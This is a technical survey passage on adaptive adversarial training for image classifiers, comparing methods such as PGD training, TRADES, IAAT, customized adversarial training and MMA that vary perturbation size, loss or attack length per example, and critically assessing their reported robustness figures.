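# Adaptive adversarial training: setting perturbation size, loss and attack length for each example

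## Adversarial training with one setting for every example

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist inputs that have been deliberately altered to cause errors. In most studies the classifier is a neural network that labels small photographs. The training procedure attacks each photograph by using the network's own gradients to alter it, then trains the network to label the altered copy correctly. The standard method uses the same limit on how much the attack can change the image, the same number of attack steps and the same loss for every example. Adaptive adversarial training lets some of these settings differ between examples.

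### The min-max problem and the PGD attack

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it is very close to one the classifier gets right. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of training on such inputs to Szegedy and colleagues (2014), who mixed them with clean ones. Most work on images measures closeness by the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all pixel values i, and ε is called the perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, so each red, green or blue value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may rise or fall by at most 8.

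Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the perturbation, and L for the loss, normally cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y). The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss. If the inner maximum is small enough at some image, no perturbation in the ball can fool the network there. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network of useful size, so in practice training uses an approximate attack.

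The usual one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the ball and repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function discards everything but that direction, so each value moves by exactly the step size α. The projection Π then returns any value that has left its allowed range to the nearest value inside it. Take ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, as Mądry and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, and follow three invented pixel values through two steps, in units of 1/255:

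| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 200 | 3 |
| Allowed range | 112 to 128 | 192 to 208 | 0 to 11 |
| Random start | 125 | 207 | 1 |
| Sign of gradient, step 1 | + | + | − |
| After the move | 127 | 209 | −1 |
| After projection | 127 | 208 | 0 |
| Sign of gradient, step 2 | + | − | − |
| After the move | 129 | 206 | −2 |
| After projection | 128 | 206 | 0 |

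In the first step, pixel B moves one unit outside its allowed range, and the projection returns it to 208. Pixel C would fall below 0, the value for black, so the attack sets it to 0. The attack then recomputes the gradient for the second step, and the sign for B has flipped at the new point. Mądry and colleagues ran seven such steps, which can move a pixel value by up to 14 units, nearly the full 16-unit width of its range.

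An ordinary training step on the altered images then updates the weights. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, the gradient at the inner maximum is a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses lay in a narrow band without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

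The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images when it was trained only on clean images. Some small networks that could learn to classify clean images well predicted the same class for every image after training against PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that the decision boundary has to separate balls around the examples instead of single points, which requires a more complicated boundary and therefore a larger network.

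### TRADES and the price of a changed prediction

Many adaptive methods build on a different loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. One is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The other is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where a perturbation can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

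$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x')\,\|\,f(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to measure how far the predicted probabilities f(x′) are from f(x), and does not use the true label. β is the weight on this second term. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ instead of β; the form with β and KL appears, for instance, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020).) When β is near zero, training optimizes almost only for clean accuracy. As β grows, training increasingly favors a classifier whose predictions hardly change, and the KL term is zero for a classifier that outputs the same probabilities for every image.

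Zhang and colleagues constructed a case where clean accuracy and robustness conflict completely. Inputs lie on a line, and the true label switches every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no clean error, but an attack can defeat it on every input because a switch is always within reach. A constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs, with or without an attack. The conflict is milder on real images, but it persists. When Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising β further to 5 gave 50.6% and 81.7%, so the second increase gained much less robustness per point of clean accuracy lost.

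### How to read a robustness figure

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a named attack at a named ε. The attack needs naming because it can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the worst perturbations within ε, and a weak attack makes that bound loose.

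PGD can be weak even with many steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. If a network multiplies all its output scores by a large constant, its decisions stay the same, but the predicted probability of the chosen class comes so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, leaving PGD without a direction in which to change the image. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. The first two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all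 four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components using AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than ten points lower for 13. A model from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the TRADES model from 56.43% to 53.08%, so a drop of about three points is normal for sound adversarial training. A model by Wang and Zhang (2019) fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, which means that most of its apparent advantage came from weaker testing. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It has become the standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with it, covered more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

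Robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy throughout training. Under 10-step PGD, it peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. They also found it in TRADES, whose robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% in their reproduction. Papers therefore distinguish the best checkpoint (the saved weights with the highest robust accuracy) from the last one. The eight-point gap is larger than the gain reported for many new methods. Rice and colleagues found that the best checkpoint from standard adversarial training matched the 56.6%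 that had made TRADES look like a clear advance. They chose that checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set, which inflates the result somewhat, but the TRADES figure depended on the same kind of choice.

### What the standard method fixes

Bai and colleagues call PGD training the standard way to do adversarial training in practice. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, describe the general procedure as an algorithm that takes the perturbation size, step size, number of steps and loss functions as inputs. The algorithm fixes these inputs before it loops over the examples, so they are the same for every example, although each could in principle depend on the example.

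The perturbation size ε is 8/255 for every CIFAR-10 image. An adaptive method could use a smaller ε for images on which a small change already fools the network, and a larger one for images on which no permitted change does. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) does this by ranking images by the network's confidence, and still describes the fixed 8/255 as what earlier methods use. The form of the loss is also the same for every example, though a method could add a term or use a different loss for examples that the network misclassifies. Each example's loss has equal weight in the average, and TRADES uses one β throughout; an adaptive method could give more weight to examples near the decision boundary. The number of attack steps is fixed too, commonly at seven or ten in training, but the attack could stop on an image as soon as the network misclassifies it.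 The step size is also fixed, but could depend on how the gradient behaves on each image.

### When the perturbation size exceeds the margin

A small example illustrates the argument for varying ε. In *CAT* (customized adversarial training), Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) generated two classes of points that a straight line separates with a margin of 1.75 on each side. The margin of a point is its distance from the decision boundary. Ordinary training found the right line, and adversarial training with ε = 1 found nearly the same one. With ε = 4, adversarial training produced a visibly distorted boundary that misclassified points any sensible line would classify correctly.

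For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution, which is to move each point a distance ε straight towards the boundary. At ε = 1, the nearest points still have a margin of 0.75, and the correct line classifies every perturbed point correctly. At ε = 4, the same points end up 2.25 past the boundary, on the wrong side. A more flexible boundary would not help, because points of opposite classes can be as little as 3.5 apart, so balls of radius 4 around them overlap. Any classifier must therefore misclassify some perturbed examples, and the optimisation determines which.

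Using the same ε for every example can ruin a good boundary. Suppose two positive points lie on a line at 1.75 and 10, two negative points lie at −1.75 and −10, and ε is 4. A boundary at 0 classifies all four correctly, but an attack can push either inner point across it. If the boundary moves to −2.3, the positive point at 1.75 is safe because it is just over 4 away, but the negative point at −1.75 is misclassified even without an attack. The second boundary has one worst-case error instead of two, so it is better by that count, although it adds an error on clean data. Cross-entropy is smoother than an error count and would leave the boundary at 0 for data this symmetrical, but with uneven data it makes a similar trade-off between clean and worst-case errors.

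Cheng and colleagues give a second reason. The training label assigns full confidence to the original class even when the attack has moved the example right up to the boundary, where a good two-class classifier should be undecided.

This does not carry over directly to deep networks, which can often fit what the line cannot. Cheng and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 at three fixed perturbation sizes and attacked each version at ε = 0.01. The version trained at 0.01 resisted the attack on 99.96% of training images and 69.79% of test images. For the version trained at 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the figures were 99.16% and 66.04%. Both fit the training set almost perfectly, so the larger ε modestly worsened generalisation to new images. The comparison also leaves out any advantage the second version has against attacks stronger than 0.01. The loss of clean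 accuracy is easier to see. For a fast form of adversarial training with a single attack step, *SORA* (2026) reports clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 87.9% after training at ε = 4/255, 79.9% at 8/255 and 67.7% at 16/255.

Nothing so far shows that examples need individual perturbation sizes, since a uniform ε of 1 works perfectly well in the straight-line problem. Individual sizes become useful when the boundary can bend, because a small uniform ε lets it pass close to points that could have a larger margin. They also have a drawback that doesn't appear in the toy problem. The test applies the same ε to every image, so if training perturbs a photograph by at most 2/255, similar test photographs will still be attacked at 8/255, and the model will probably misclassify many of them. An adaptive method that shrinks ε for such images has to make up for this loss with higher clean accuracy or greater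 robustness on other images.

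## Searching for a perturbation size for each example

One way to choose ε for an image is to attack it at several sizes and see which ones fool the network. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) based a training method called IAAT on this idea in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*. They wanted each image to have the largest ε at which the ball around it contains no image of another class. Nobody can compute that limit for a photograph, so IAAT instead checks whether PGD fools the current network.

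### How IAAT updates ε

The objective is the min-max problem of standard adversarial training with a separate ε for each training example i:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_i} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Training begins with a warm-up of standard adversarial training at ε = 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the warm-up lasts five epochs (passes through the training set) for ResNet-18 and ten for a wider network. Without the warm-up, the search would start on a network whose predictions are still random. PGD would succeed on almost every example, and every ε would shrink quickly.

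After the warm-up, the algorithm takes the ε it stored for an image in the previous epoch and runs ten-step PGD at ε + γ, where γ is 1.9/255. If the network still predicts the correct label, ε + γ becomes the candidate. If the attack succeeds, the algorithm runs PGD again at the stored ε, which becomes the candidate if the network predicts correctly. If this attack succeeds too, the candidate is ε − γ, which the algorithm does not test. The new ε is 0.9 times the stored value plus 0.1 times the candidate. The algorithm stores the new ε for the next epoch and runs PGD at that size to produce the training image.

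Here is an invented image in its first three epochs after the warm-up, in units of 1/255:

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored ε | 8.00 | 8.19 | 8.19 |
| PGD at ε + γ | fails at 9.90 | succeeds at 10.09 | succeeds at 10.09 |
| PGD at ε | not needed | fails at 8.19 | succeeds at 8.19 |
| Candidate | 9.90 | 8.19 | 6.29 |
| New ε | 8.19 | 8.19 | 8.00 |

The smoothing makes the search slow. No ε can move by more than 0.19 in an epoch, so an image on which every attack succeeds needs about 42 epochs to go from 8 to zero. This keeps the chance success or failure of one attack from changing ε much. In the runs that Balaji and colleagues plotted, the average ε settled near 11/255, above the usual 8/255, and the values for individual images spread further apart during training.

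When the network misclassifies an image without any attack, IAAT trains on the unaltered image, in effect dropping its ε to zero at once. IAAT goes back to the stored ε as soon as the network classifies the clean image correctly.

The search needs one or two attacks per image in addition to the one that produces the training image, which doubles or triples the computation for attacks. Balaji and colleagues reduced this computation on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They searched with 10-step PGD, trained with 30-step PGD and kept every ε at or above 4/255. Training a ResNet-50 still took 92 hours on 64 graphics processors.

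### What IAAT gains and loses

The CIFAR results below come from PGD with 1,000 steps and two random restarts at ε = 8/255. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into 100 classes. All figures are percentages.

| | Clean, standard | Clean, IAAT | PGD-1000, standard | PGD-1000, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20 | 87.26 | 42.36 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85 | 91.34 | 44.84 | 46.54 |
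| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11 | 63.90 | 19.91 | 17.11 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58 | 68.80 | 25.49 | 24.36 |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 gained four points of clean accuracy and lost about one point of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and lost 2.8 points of robust accuracy, a seventh of its already low total. The wide network on CIFAR-10 seems to have gained in both, but the evidence is less clear. Balaji and colleagues give its clean accuracy as 91.34% in one table and 90.67% in two others. The network also scored lower than it did with standard training, 58.20% against 62.77%, on adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the same model.

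Attack length affects such comparisons. Balaji and colleagues also tested mixup adversarial training, which trains on blends of images. On ResNet-18 it trailed IAAT by half a point under PGD-10 and by 2.7 points under PGD-1000.

On ImageNet the cost depends heavily on the ε of the test. The standard model trained at 16/255, and both models faced PGD-1000:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
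|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.99 | 50.89 | 49.11 | 44.71 | 35.82 |
| IAAT | 62.71 | 61.52 | 54.63 | 39.90 | 22.72 |

IAAT does better than the standard model at perturbation sizes up to 8/255 and worse from 12/255. At 16/255 its robust accuracy is more than a third lower than the standard model's, as one would expect from training many images at smaller sizes than the test uses. These attacks were easier to resist than those on CIFAR, because each had to produce one particular wrong class, picked at random, whereas any error counted on CIFAR.

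A smaller uniform ε also raises clean accuracy, so a comparison with standard adversarial training at 8/255 alone can't show that individual sizes help. Balaji and colleagues therefore trained standard models at each fixed ε from 1/255 to 8/255 and plotted their clean accuracy against their robust accuracy. As ε increased, clean accuracy fell and robust accuracy rose. On both CIFAR datasets, IAAT has higher clean accuracy than a fixed-ε model of equal robustness, with or without the warm-up. Without the warm-up, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has 89.62% clean accuracy and 38.08% accuracy under PGD-1000.

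This is the right kind of comparison and the best evidence for IAAT. It doesn't separate the effect of individual ε values from that of training on misclassified images without an attack, since every IAAT model on the plot uses both. The curve for the standard models may also be too low. The standard ResNet-18 of Balaji and colleagues reached 43.79% accuracy under PGD-10. For the same architecture, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, measured 52.72% under PGD-20, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Robust overfitting could explain most of this nine-point difference, since Balaji and colleagues list 200 epochs of training and no early stopping, and Rice and colleagues lost eight points to robust overfitting. If early stopping improved the standard models more than IAAT, IAAT's advantage would shrink or disappear.

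### Do the balls really overlap?

Balaji and colleagues justify IAAT by arguing that standard adversarial training at 8/255 sets an impossible task, because the balls around images of different classes overlap. Their example is a CIFAR-10 bird whose ball contains images of deer. A network that answered "bird" throughout that ball would misclassify those deer. On this view, some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable unless the bird has a smaller ε.

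In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found the nearest training image with a different label for each CIFAR-10 training image, using exact search and the ℓ∞ distance on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The smallest such distance was 0.212. Two balls of radius ε overlap only if their centres are less than 2ε apart, and for ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) this threshold is 0.062. The balls could grow to a radius of 0.106, or 27/255, before any two from different classes touched. Between test images and training images of another class, the smallest distance was 0.220. Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a dataset of photographed digits, contained a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. With those removed, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.094, still more than 0.062.

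Yang and colleagues also proved that such separation makes perfect robustness possible in principle. Suppose that any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, and define for each class i

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

where 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all inputs of class i. The classifier picks the class with the smallest value, which is the nearest class. A perturbation of size r leaves an input at most r from its own class and at least r from every other, so any smaller perturbation leaves the decision unchanged. The function is also smooth, in the sense that f_i changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance.

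The claim of overlap is therefore wrong for the labelled photographs. But the deer that Balaji and colleagues had in mind are altered versions of the bird that look like deer. These are not in the training set, and measuring distances between existing photographs cannot rule them out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the full distribution may contain closer pairs than a finite dataset does, but argue that such pairs must be rare because the test set has none.

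The ℓ∞ distance is also a lenient measure of separation. It is the largest of 3,072 differences between pixel values, so a single value that differs by 54 levels out of 255 is enough to put two photographs 0.21 apart. Two pictures of the same bird taken a second apart would usually be at least that far apart. Classes that are widely separated in this sense can still be hard to tell apart, and the classifier in the proof requires access to every possible image of each class.

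Training results suggest that the main difficulty is generalisation. Cheng and colleagues' VGG-16, trained at ε = 0.03, resisted attacks on almost all its training images but on far fewer test images. It could not have resisted attacks on so many training images if many of the balls overlapped. Yang and colleagues also found large gaps between training and test accuracy for standard adversarial training and TRADES. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES and improved its test accuracy with and without an attack.

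IAAT can work even if its justification fails, because its algorithm never checks whether a perturbation has changed an image's true class. It lowers ε when PGD fools the current network. This can happen because the image is ambiguous. Balaji and colleagues show low-ε images that a person might also misread, and a perturbation of 16/255 visibly turns them into another class. But it can also happen when a clear image lies near a boundary that the network has put in the wrong place. Lowering ε then removes the examples that the network most needs to learn.

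### Customized adversarial training

Customized adversarial training, the method of Cheng and colleagues, starts each image's ε_i at zero and never lowers it. On each visit to an image, PGD attacks it at ε_i + η, with η = 0.005, or about 1.3/255. If the attack fails, ε_i rises by η, up to a maximum of 8/255; otherwise it stays the same. In both cases the network trains on the resulting image, so the search adds almost no computation. An image that resists every attack reaches the maximum on its seventh visit. Unlike IAAT, the method never uses more than 8/255, and it cannot undo an increase that later proves too large.

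To meet their objection to labels that demand full confidence at the decision boundary, Cheng and colleagues also soften the label in proportion to ε_i:

$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\varepsilon_i)\, y_i + c\,\varepsilon_i \cdot \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\mathbf{1})$$

Here y_i is the original label as a vector, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, Dirichlet(**1**) is a vector of class probabilities drawn uniformly at random, and c is 10. The weight of the random part rises from 0.1 at ε_i = 0.01 to 0.31 at the maximum ε_i of 8/255. At that maximum, the correct class's target is about 0.72 on average.

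The formula does not quite follow from the objection. If an attack moves an image exactly to the boundary, the image's label should be uncertain regardless of whether the boundary was 0.01 or 0.03 away. But the formula gives a much softer label to an image that started 0.03 away. It gives the softest labels to images at the maximum ε, many of which may still be far from the boundary after the attack.

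Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for individual sizes. They derive a bound on test error that grows with the average of 1/m over the training examples, where m measures how much the input and the network's output must change before the prediction is wrong. An example with m = 0.01 adds 100 to the sum and one with m = 0.1 adds 10, so a few fragile examples can make up most of it. A large uniform ε that increases m for most images but leaves it very small for some could therefore make the bound worse. The bound applies only to networks with no training errors, and it does not show that the update rule increases m for the fragile examples.

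In an ablation on VGG-16, Cheng and colleagues tested individual ε values without softened labels, and softened labels with a fixed ε. Neither significantly raised robust accuracy over standard adversarial training, but the combination did. The result for individual ε values agrees with IAAT, which mostly improved clean accuracy.

### The claim of 73% robust accuracy

For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues reported 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% under PGD-20 at 8/255. The best earlier method in their comparison had 58.56% under PGD. Such a large gain needs scrutiny. Their own second test used Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), which replaces cross-entropy with the difference between the highest wrong score and the score of the correct class. The same network reached only 61.88% under C&W, so PGD overstated its robustness by at least 11.5 points.

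A second version of the method adds a term like the C&W loss to the training objective. It reached 89.61% accuracy on clean images, 73.16% under PGD and 71.67% under C&W. The added term may have made the network more robust in general or only against attacks that use this loss. Telling which would require testing it against another kind of attack.

The results at larger perturbation sizes give further reason for doubt. Cheng and colleagues tested sizes up to 0.07 (about 18/255) and described the accuracy curve as quite flat at the larger sizes, although they trained only with sizes up to 8/255. Accuracy should fall steeply past that point, and when it doesn't, the attack is probably failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

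Softened labels can cause this kind of failure. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks, random noise and softened labels. These models looked robust under PGD only because the training had made their gradients useless to the attack. The effect was much weaker when training used multi-step attacks. Cheng and colleagues used ten steps, so the finding is a reason to test their models more rigorously, but it does not refute their results.

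In Cheng and colleagues' own checks, raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 500 lowered VGG-16's accuracy by only about two points, but more steps help little if the gradient points the wrong way. They also tested their wide network on adversarial examples made for an undefended network, and it classified 88.66% of them correctly, compared with 85.84% for standard adversarial training. This test is too easy to reveal a difference of 15 or 20 points in real robustness.

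Later results make the 73% figure harder to believe. Four years later, the best wide network that Fakorede and colleagues trained reached 61.89% under PGD-20 and 56.22% under AutoAttack. Cheng and colleagues reported no AutoAttack result in their 2020 paper, and their figure will remain unconfirmed until someone runs an independent AutoAttack test.

### Setting ε from a formula

Fakorede and colleagues replaced the search with a formula. It takes the network's predicted probabilities for the clean image, so it needs no extra attacks and no stored values. One of their two rules uses the gap between the probability of the correct class y and that of the most likely wrong class:

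$$g_i = p_y - \max_{k \ne y} p_k, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \tfrac{8}{255}\, e^{a\, g_i}$$

They call this gap a margin, but it is a difference in probabilities, not a distance in pixel values. With a = 0.58, their setting for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an image with probability 0.7 for the correct class and 0.2 for the runner-up gets ε = 10.7/255. An image with probability 0.2 for the correct class and 0.6 for a wrong one gets ε = 6.3/255. At this setting, ε can range from 4.5/255 to 14.3/255.

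The other rule replaces the gap with a kind of standard deviation, measured around the probability of the correct class:

$$d_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} (p_k - p_y)^2}$$

where C is the number of classes. Since d_i is never negative, no image gets less than 8/255. The squaring has an odd consequence. With a = 0.62 and ten classes, an image on which the network is completely undecided gets 8/255, while one that it misclassifies with full confidence gets 9.7/255, although the stated purpose is to give vulnerable images the smaller sizes.

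The reasoning behind both rules differs from that of IAAT. Balaji and colleagues mainly wanted to spare images near the boundary. Fakorede and colleagues wanted harder attacks on images far from it, because an attack at 8/255 barely raises the loss there and the network learns little from the result. On CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, they found:

| | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
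| ResNet-18, standard | 84.10 | 52.72 | 47.95 |
| ResNet-18, probability gap | 83.78 | 56.25 | 49.96 |
| ResNet-18, deviation | 83.56 | 56.69 | 50.01 |
| WideResNet-34-10, standard | 86.21 | 56.12 | 51.92 |
| WideResNet-34-10, probability gap | 86.82 | 59.18 | 54.16 |
| WideResNet-34-10, deviation | 86.09 | 59.36 | 54.08 |

Accuracy improves by about two points under AutoAttack, compared with three to four under PGD. Clean accuracy hardly changes. Adding the probability-gap rule to TRADES also raised AutoAttack accuracy on the wide network from 53.06% to 54.38%. Fakorede and colleagues also saw gains on SVHN and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These results are better evidence of added robustness than those for either IAAT or customized adversarial training.

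It is less clear that the gain comes from using different sizes for different images. The adaptive models trained at 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs and used individual sizes only afterwards, and most of those sizes were probably above 8/255. A larger uniform ε can help by itself. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that raising the training ε by 10 or 20 per cent for every image slightly improved robustness at 8/255 and brought standard adversarial training level with TRADES. Training at 8.8/255 gave 82.13% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy. Isolating the effect of individual sizes would require a comparison with a model trained at 4/255 for 80 epochs and then at one larger ε for all images, which the main results of Fakorede and colleagues do not include.

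### Using the direction of the attack

Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, look at the direction of a perturbation instead of the network's confidence. Natural images occupy only a small part of the space of all pixel combinations, and many researchers picture that part as a curved surface, or manifold. A perturbation can move an image along the surface, towards other plausible images, or away from it. Yi and colleagues argue that training on perturbations that lead off the surface distorts the decision boundary and lowers clean accuracy.

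Their method, TART, has to estimate the surface first. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it, learns the structure of the training images. Changing one of those numbers slightly and reconstructing the image gives a direction along the surface. The collected directions form the columns of a matrix A for each image. TART then attacks the image x at 8/255 to get x\* and measures the part of the perturbation that lies along the surface:

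$$\big\| A (A^{\top} A)^{-1} A^{\top} (x^{*} - x) \big\|$$

The model trains on attacked images for the half of each batch with the larger values and on clean images for the other half, so ε is either 8/255 or zero for each example.

On CIFAR-10, TART raised the clean accuracy of a wide network at the end of training from 81.53% to 83.47%, and its AutoAttack accuracy from 35.89% to 36.58%. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 49.94% to 53.19%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell slightly, from 25.34% to 25.11%. Training took 1.24 times as long as with the standard method.

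The AutoAttack figures on CIFAR-10 are about 16 points below the 51.92% that Fakorede and colleagues measured for standard training of a similar network. Yi and colleagues trained without random crops and flips, because these would change the image and make the stored matrices useless. Crops and flips are routine in adversarial training, so TART's gains have not yet been shown in the setting where most people would use it.

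Training half of each batch on clean images would probably raise clean accuracy whichever half was chosen. To test the choice itself, Yi and colleagues used artificial data on a hemisphere, where the directions along the surface are known exactly. In one setting, with 100 dimensions, four classes and ε = 0.03, TART attacked the examples with the largest components along the surface and reached 95.3% clean and 63.1% robust accuracy. Attacking those with the smallest components gave 91.9% and 57.5%, so the direction clearly matters in that setting. For photographs the surface can only be estimated, and the main CIFAR-10 comparison is with training that attacks every image, so it does not separate the effect of the selection from the effect of keeping half the batch clean.

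### Adjusting perturbations during training

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Adaptive Perturbation Radii for Adversarial Training*, also try to avoid the computation a search requires. Their framework adjusts each example's ε during training and applies to both deep networks and kernel support vector machines, an older family of classifiers. They report better robustness with no loss of clean accuracy, and a running time competitive with that of search methods.

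For text, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, adapt the perturbation without giving each example its own size. They worked with BERT, a language model, and perturbed its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. PGD with k steps produces k successive changes δ₁ to δ_k and normally adds them up. Zhu and colleagues give each step a weight w_t, with the weights summing to 1, and train on

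$$x + k\sum_{t=1}^{k} w_t\, \delta_t$$

Equal weights give ordinary PGD. Training updates the weights along with the network, using gradients, and all training examples share the same weights.

Zhu and colleagues tested the models with attacks that alter the words or spelling of a text. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, adding the weights to PGD raised accuracy under the word-substitution attack TextFooler from 12.96% to 16.06%, or by 27 of the 872 test sentences. Clean accuracy stayed at 89%. With FreeLB, a training method that averages the loss over all the attack steps, accuracy rose more, from 9.98% to 15.69%, but training took 18% longer. On full-length film reviews and news articles the gains were mostly small, and some results got worse. On the news articles, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 39.70% to 37.26% for one of the methods they extended. They suggest that length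 is the reason, because the attacks may replace a fixed share of the words and so can change more of them in a longer text.

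## Maximizing each example's distance to the decision boundary

IAAT and customized adversarial training approach a suitable ε for each image in small steps over many epochs. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) instead proposed max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which estimates each image's distance to the decision boundary (its margin) every time the image is used in training, and attacks the image at that distance. The training step is then meant to push the boundary further away.

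### The margin as an objective

The margin of an image x with label y is the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it:

$$d_\theta(x,y) = \min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(x+\delta,\, y) \ge 0$$

L is the logit margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. It is negative where the network is right, zero on the boundary and positive where the network is wrong. The perturbation that attains the minimum is the shortest successful perturbation, δ\*.

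MMA training has different objectives for the images that the network currently gets right (the set S⁺) and those it gets wrong (S⁻):

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i \in S^+} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i, y_i)\} \; + \; w \sum_{j \in S^-} J_\theta(x_j, y_j)$$

The first sum is a hinge. With d_max = 12/255, an image with a margin of 5/255 contributes 7/255, and an image with a margin of 12/255 or more contributes nothing. The second sum, weighted by w, applies an ordinary classification loss J, such as cross-entropy, to the unaltered images in S⁻. A misclassified image has a margin of zero, and small changes to the network's weights usually leave it at zero, so the margin provides no useful gradient until the network classifies the image correctly.

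### Why training at the boundary increases the margin

Danskin's theorem relies on the weights not affecting which perturbations the attack may use. This holds in standard adversarial training, but in MMA training the constraint depends on the weights, so the theorem does not apply directly and Ding and colleagues needed another argument.

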